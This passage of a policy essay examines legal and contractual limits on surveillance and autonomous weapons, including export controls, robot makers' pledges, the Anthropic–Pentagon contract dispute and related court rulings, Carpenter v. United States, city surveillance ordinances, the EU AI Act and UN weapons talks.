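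A low refusal rate could mean that officials approve nearly everything, or that companies do not apply for sales they expect officials to block. Suppose companies consider 100 risky sales, drop 60 because of the licence requirement, and apply for the other 40. If officials refuse two, the refusal rate is 5%, although the controls have stopped 62 sales. If companies drop none and officials refuse five of the 100, the refusal rate is the same, but the controls have stopped only five sales. Governments could help distinguish these cases by publishing refusals by product and destination, and how often exporters notified them of suspected misuse.

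Buyers sometimes divert surveillance equipment to somebody else, but there is no good estimate of how often. In 2011 researchers found internet filtering devices from the American company Blue Coat in Syria, which was under American sanctions. A distributor in Dubai had told the manufacturer that the devices were for customers in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2013 the distributor agreed to pay a penalty of $2.8 million. The licensing rules depended on what the distributor said about the customer, and the devices were already in use when the false statement was discovered.

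The effect of refusing an export licence depends on who else can supply the product. If Chinese engineers could not yet build the Golden Shield themselves in 2001, as the plaintiffs claim, a refusal by American companies might have delayed it for years. Today a ministry that cannot buy facial recognition in Europe can try a supplier in China, which does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls.

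## Limits on use: contract terms, warrants, local approval and bans

An export licence limits a government only until the equipment arrives. After that, other rules have to limit how officials use it, and these may come from the supplier's contract, a court, a city council, a parliament or a treaty. They differ in whom they bind and who would notice a breach, and some are much easier to remove than others.

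### Pledges by robot makers

In August 2014 Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian company with military customers, promised not to build armed robots that act without a human in the loop. Its co-founder Ryan Gariepy said it would keep working for those customers in areas such as logistics and reconnaissance. The promise therefore did not cover surveillance, and it bound only Clearpath.

In an October 2022 open letter, Clearpath, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They also promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and look for technical features that reduce the risk. They said they had no objection to the existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and enforce their laws.

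A manufacturer can ask questions before a sale, but it usually can't see what happens to a robot afterwards. In 2021 the art group MSCHF mounted a paintball gun on a Boston Dynamics robot and let people fire it over the internet. Boston Dynamics could object because MSCHF had advertised the project, but a security agency would not advertise such a use. In 2024 the Chinese army displayed a robot dog carrying a rifle that looked like a Unitree model. Unitree said it did not sell to the army, which could be true if the army bought the robot from somebody else.

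Police can also use an unarmed robot to film a demonstration without breaking the pledge. New York's police gave up a leased Boston Dynamics robot in 2021 after a public outcry, then announced in 2023, under a new mayor, that they would buy two. In Massachusetts, Boston Dynamics and the ACLU have supported a bill to restrict armed robots, which would also bind companies that never signed the pledge.

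A company can withdraw a pledge without anyone's permission. In 2018, after employees protested Project Maven, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed both promises in February 2025.

Suppliers have more power over how a product is used when it runs on their own servers. In August 2025 The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and in September it cut off some of the services the unit was using. Journalists had discovered the breach, and Microsoft said it did not look at customers' content. The Guardian also reported that the unit moved the data out within days of the first article and planned to store it with Amazon. The surveillance therefore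 probably continued without Microsoft.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The biggest test of a supplier's terms began as a contract negotiation. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning weapons that select and attack targets without human control.

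Both limits existed only as written terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivery. Before the dispute, the Pentagon had not treated the limits as a danger. It had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

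In autumn 2025 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept a lawful-use clause, which lets a government customer use a product for any purpose the law allows. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause into every AI contract. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions.

Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on the 27th. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either declare it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and ordered military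 contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.

Anthropic excluded autonomous weapons because it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for them, and a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Amodei said military decisions belonged to the department, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

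The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law should set the limits. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. According to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want to depend on such a call in the middle of an operation. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Michael took this as a sign that the company might disable its software. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

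The Pentagon's principle is reasonable, because voters cannot remove a technology executive, and a company with worse values could use the same leverage to impose worse limits. But the principle protects people only where the law covers the use in question. No American statute bans autonomous weapons. The main restriction is a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Officials are also the first to decide what the law allows, often in secret.

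The Venezuela episode shows how hard it is for a supplier to detect a breach. Anthropic could find out how its own product had been used only by asking another company, and the Pentagon then treated the question as a reason to distrust Anthropic.

### The terms other AI companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the contract protected its "red lines", which included those against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The published wording barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a term prohibiting intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with commercially purchased personal data.

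These terms cover nearly the same subjects as Anthropic's, but the government has more control over what they mean. If the Pentagon dropped its requirement for human judgment, the clause on weapons would lose much of its force. An agency could use the word "intentional" to excuse data it gathers while looking for something else. But OpenAI said it would run the model in the cloud with its own safety software and involve security-cleared employees, which should give it a better chance of noticing misuse than Anthropic had. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

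Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly accepted the lawful-use standard for classified work too. Press reports in April 2026 described a similar agreement with Google. Under its reported terms, the model should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no veto over lawful operations.

Even a supplier that detects a breach may now be unable to act on it. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a presidential memo in June barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approved.

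A government also needs only one willing supplier. Suppose five companies make a good enough model, and each independently refuses an unrestricted contract with probability 0.8. All five refuse with probability 0.8^5, or about 0.33, so the government gets an unrestricted contract about 67% of the time. Refusal is much less likely to stop the government here than in the earlier example of a crackdown, where four refusals among ten units of soldiers were enough. A refusal hinders the government more when one company's model is far better than the rest, but that advantage may last only a few months.

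### The two court cases

The government had relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March 2026.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Defence procurement law, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
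| Decision | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Latest position | Ruling in effect in late September, appeal expected | Request for rehearing undecided on 20 November |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a risk. The Pentagon had first claimed that the company might have a back door into its deployed models, but later retreated from this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

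The Pentagon's own conduct also undermined its case. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had proposed using a law that would treat the company as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The government's lawyers made a serious argument about trust. They told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, as Huamani reported in *Judge* (2026). A buyer who can't fully inspect a product has good reason to care about who made it. But this concern applies to every AI supplier, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

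Her ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic or accept its terms. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the ruling also covered orders by eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, to stop using the company's products. The government had already appealed against Lin's earlier temporary order, according to Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026), and Axios expected it to appeal against the August ruling too (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

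The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the broader 2018 statute. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic can "manipulate" Claude in a way that denies the Pentagon a function, because it shapes what each new version will do, and that its motives don't matter. The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. It had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so the two rulings are compatible.

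Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The statute lists "manipulate" next to words such as "sabotage", and she concluded that it covers deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking a designation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggest it had other threats in mind.

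Henderson's reading seems better than the majority's. Every developer shapes its model through training, so under the majority's reading almost any developer that refuses a military use could count as a security risk. The Pentagon has a strong case for choosing another supplier, but it can do that without calling the first one a security risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. But Constantin reports that the Pentagon had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by September. A complete victory would help the company's business but would not restore its limits on what the Pentagon does with AI.

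Congress may give some protection to future suppliers that refuse contract terms. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that the next defence appropriation bill includes a ban on designating a domestic company as a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. This would make refusing safer, though the Pentagon could still buy from another supplier.

### Warrants and the data that agencies buy

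A lawful-use clause protects people only as much as the law does. In the United States, the most important law on tracking people is the Fourth Amendment, which protects them against unreasonable searches. It binds federal, state and local officials, but not private companies acting on their own.

For decades, courts held that people lose most of this protection for information they give to a company, such as a bank or a phone network. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which the Baltimore judges later applied to aerial cameras, narrowed that rule. While investigating a series of robberies, the FBI had obtained 127 days of Timothy Carpenter's phone location records, with 12,898 location points, about 101 a day. A judge had approved the request under a lower standard than the probable cause that a warrant requires.

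The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that obtaining at least seven days of cell phone location records is a search, and that police generally need a warrant except in emergencies. The majority said it was not ruling on ordinary security cameras, lists of every phone near a tower, or methods used for foreign affairs and national security.

Criminal defendants are best placed to detect a breach, because prosecutors have to disclose much of their evidence. Someone whom police track but never charge may never find out. Even a defendant who finds out may gain nothing. An appeals court upheld Carpenter's convictions after the ruling, because the agents had relied in good faith on the law at the time. Secret programmes are also hard to challenge. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a suit over foreign-intelligence surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to have intercepted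 their communications.

Agencies can also avoid the warrant rule by buying location data, which many phone apps collect and brokers sell. Government lawyers have argued that *Carpenter* applies when officials compel a phone company to hand over records, not when they buy data that anyone could buy. This distinction is weak if the worry is about what the records reveal, since 127 days of someone's movements reveal just as much when an agency buys them. But *Carpenter* did not address purchases, so agencies have been able to rely on their own reading of it.

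Several US agencies have bought commercial data. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Wyden in 2021 that its staff had received permission five times in two and a half years to search purchased data on Americans' phones. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2023 that three of the department's agencies had bought phone location data without following privacy rules, and that one employee had used it to track colleagues. In March 2026 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told senators that the bureau buys commercial data.

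In a report declassified in 2023, advisers to the director of national intelligence warned that commercial data could identify every person who attended a protest. They did not say that any agency had used the data this way, and five searches in two and a half years do not amount to mass surveillance. But a protester would have no practical way to find out whether an agency had identified them.

In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219–199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. In 2025 Montana became the first state to pass a similar rule for its own agencies. The Federal Trade Commission restricted the sale of records of visits to sensitive places, such as clinics and churches, by the broker Gravy Analytics and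 its subsidiary Venntel, which had sold data to federal agencies. But the order made exceptions for national security and law enforcement.

### Local approval of surveillance equipment

Dozens of American cities and counties have surveillance ordinances, often based on a model that the ACLU began promoting in 2016. These require a public report, a hearing and a vote by elected officials before police or other local departments buy surveillance equipment or use it in a new way, and sometimes before they apply for a grant. Many also require yearly reports. The ordinances usually don't cover state police, federal agents or private camera owners.

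There is no good count of how often these votes change a decision. The known cases suggest that councils rarely refuse outright. Seattle's council reviewed a long list of equipment the city already had and generally approved it, sometimes with conditions. San Diego's council approved plate readers soon after adopting its ordinance and ended their use only after a scandal. As with export licences, though, a high approval rate leaves out proposals that departments abandon or modify because they expect opposition. Researchers could estimate this effect by comparing purchases in cities just before and after an ordinance with those in similar cities that never adopted one.

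San Francisco has one of the strictest ordinances, adopted in 2019 together with a ban on facial recognition by city departments. During the protests of May and June 2020, police got about a week of live access to a business district's network of more than 300 cameras without first asking the city's governing board. EFF discovered this through a public records request, and activists sued. A judge ruled for the city in 2022 because police had briefly used the same network for an event before the ordinance took effect.

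Police have also got round facial recognition bans by asking other agencies to run the search. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco had made at least five such requests since the city's ban, none of which produced a match. In Austin, Texas, which also had a ban, officers had received at least 13 sets of results from a neighbouring department. San Francisco's police said the requests had broken the rules, but nobody was known to have faced consequences.

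Limits on facial recognition failed in several ways in New Orleans. The city banned the technology in December 2020, then allowed it again for serious crimes in July 2022, after violence had risen. The new rules let officers submit a picture of a suspect but not search crowds live. In 2025 The Washington Post revealed that a private non-profit group with more than 200 cameras had been sending officers automatic alerts whenever its software recognised someone on a watchlist. Because the group owned the cameras and the software, the city had never made a purchase that would have triggered a review.

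Voters can weaken these ordinances too. In March 2024 San Franciscans passed Proposition E, which lets police try new surveillance technology for up to a year before they submit a policy to the board. Its supporters wanted police to respond faster to theft and other crime. It is hard to call a democratic decision an abuse, but such ordinances are useful because they require approval before use, and Proposition E reversed that order. Councils find it much easier to refuse a system before the police have solved cases with it.

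### The EU AI Act and live facial recognition

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further than local ordinances because it bans some uses outright. Since February 2025 it has barred police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to:

- find particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a real threat of a terrorist attack
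- locate or identify a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Denmark and Ireland have opt-outs from these rules on policing. Any other member state has to pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions. Police then need approval from a court or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency they can start first, but they must apply within 24 hours and, if refused, stop and delete the results. They also have to notify regulators, who report each year to the European Commission. On paper this system is much better than the American one for detecting misuse, because regulators can look for uses that lack an approval.

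The ban's main gap is that it covers "live" searches, including those with only a short delay, but not a search of recorded video the next day. Weaker rules apply to those later searches, and the EU has moved to postpone those rules from August 2026 to December 2027. A protester could still receive a fine based on recorded footage after going home, as protesters in Georgia did.

A law that Hungary passed in 2025 tested this distinction. It allowed police to ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Attendees could be fined up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Attending a banned march is a minor offence and is not on the AI Act's list, so a live search for marchers would be illegal. But Hungarian police usually send still images to a forensic institute, and lawyers disagreed about whether this counted as live. More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest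 that June, and police later said they would not fine the participants. The crowd's size and the political embarrassment probably protected the marchers more than the AI Act did.

The other, larger gap is that the Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates it. Constantin concludes that a European company refusing a military use would have to rely on its contract. The exclusion also matters for repression, because governments often describe their opponents as a security threat. The word "exclusively" offers some protection, since the Act still covers a system that police also use for ordinary crime. It does not cover a separate system inside an intelligence agency, though national law and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply.

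### UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of experts has tried to settle the elements of a new agreement, with a mandate to finish before the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so one government can block an agreement, and the talks have produced no treaty in force.

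Most governments want a treaty on autonomous weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166–3 for more talks, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. The United States joined the opponents in 2025. These votes don't bind anyone, and a treaty would bind only the states that join it. The governments with the most advanced weapons have the least reason to join, although a treaty could still influence them by making such weapons less respectable, as happened with landmines.

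Even a successful agreement under this convention would probably leave out the use that Roff worried about most. The convention covers wars, including civil wars, but expressly excludes riots and "isolated and sporadic acts of violence". Its rules could therefore cover an autonomous weapon in Tigray but not the same weapon above a demonstration in a peaceful capital. The Chemical Weapons Convention already makes a similar distinction for tear gas, which it bans as a method of warfare but allows police to use on crowds at home.

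Human rights law allows police officers to kill only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life, so a machine that attacked peaceful marchers would clearly violate it. Campaigners such as Human Rights Watch want a new treaty on autonomous weapons that covers law enforcement as well as war, negotiated at the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. Such a treaty would close the gap in the rules, but inspectors would struggle to check compliance, because a software update can turn a remotely controlled weapon into an autonomous one without changing its appearance.

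### Which limits survive a hostile government

| Limit | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Who might notice a breach | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's terms | One customer | A forbidden use | Supplier, if it runs the system; otherwise journalists | Supplier, or a customer who changes supplier |
| Warrant rule | Police and other officials | A search, but not clearly a purchase | Defendants and their lawyers | Supreme Court, or a constitutional amendment |
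| Approval ordinance | A city's own departments | A purchase or new use | Residents, councillors, journalists | Council, local voters or the state |
| EU ban | Police in EU countries, apart from the Danish and Irish opt-outs | A live face search in public | Regulators and courts | EU lawmakers together |
| Weapons treaty | States that join | Use in war | Other states, investigators | Any member, for itself, by leaving |

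Contract terms are the easiest limit for a government to remove. The Pentagon banned Anthropic three days after giving it an ultimatum, and had a new supplier the same evening. City ordinances lasted longer, but New Orleans reversed its ban after 19 months. An ordinary statute can last for decades when no majority wants to change it, as the German toll law has. But it gives little protection against a government that controls parliament, as the Georgian fines showed.

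Rules that several institutions have to change together are stronger. Hungary's government could pass its own law on Pride but could not repeal the AI Act, and an American president cannot overrule *Carpenter*. These limits still depend on enforcement, and a government can leave an international system. Russia had stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights ten months before the European Court ruled for the Moscow protester Glukhin.

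All of these limits work better with outside scrutiny, because officials rarely reported breaches themselves. Journalists or campaigners exposed the violations in New Orleans, San Francisco and Austin, and the storage of Palestinians' calls. A hostile government will therefore often target the press, public records and independent auditors before it repeals a privacy law. A city could make this scrutiny harder to block by having its surveillance software automatically send search logs to a court or an auditor outside the police's control.

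The amount of stored data also determines how much a repeal exposes. If a new government cancelled every privacy rule on its first day, police could look back only one month in a city that deletes number plate records after 30 days. But if a carmaker had kept 15 years of location data, they could look back to a time when drivers had no reason to fear the government. The new government could order companies to collect more, but that would take time, and people would have some chance to notice and change what they do.
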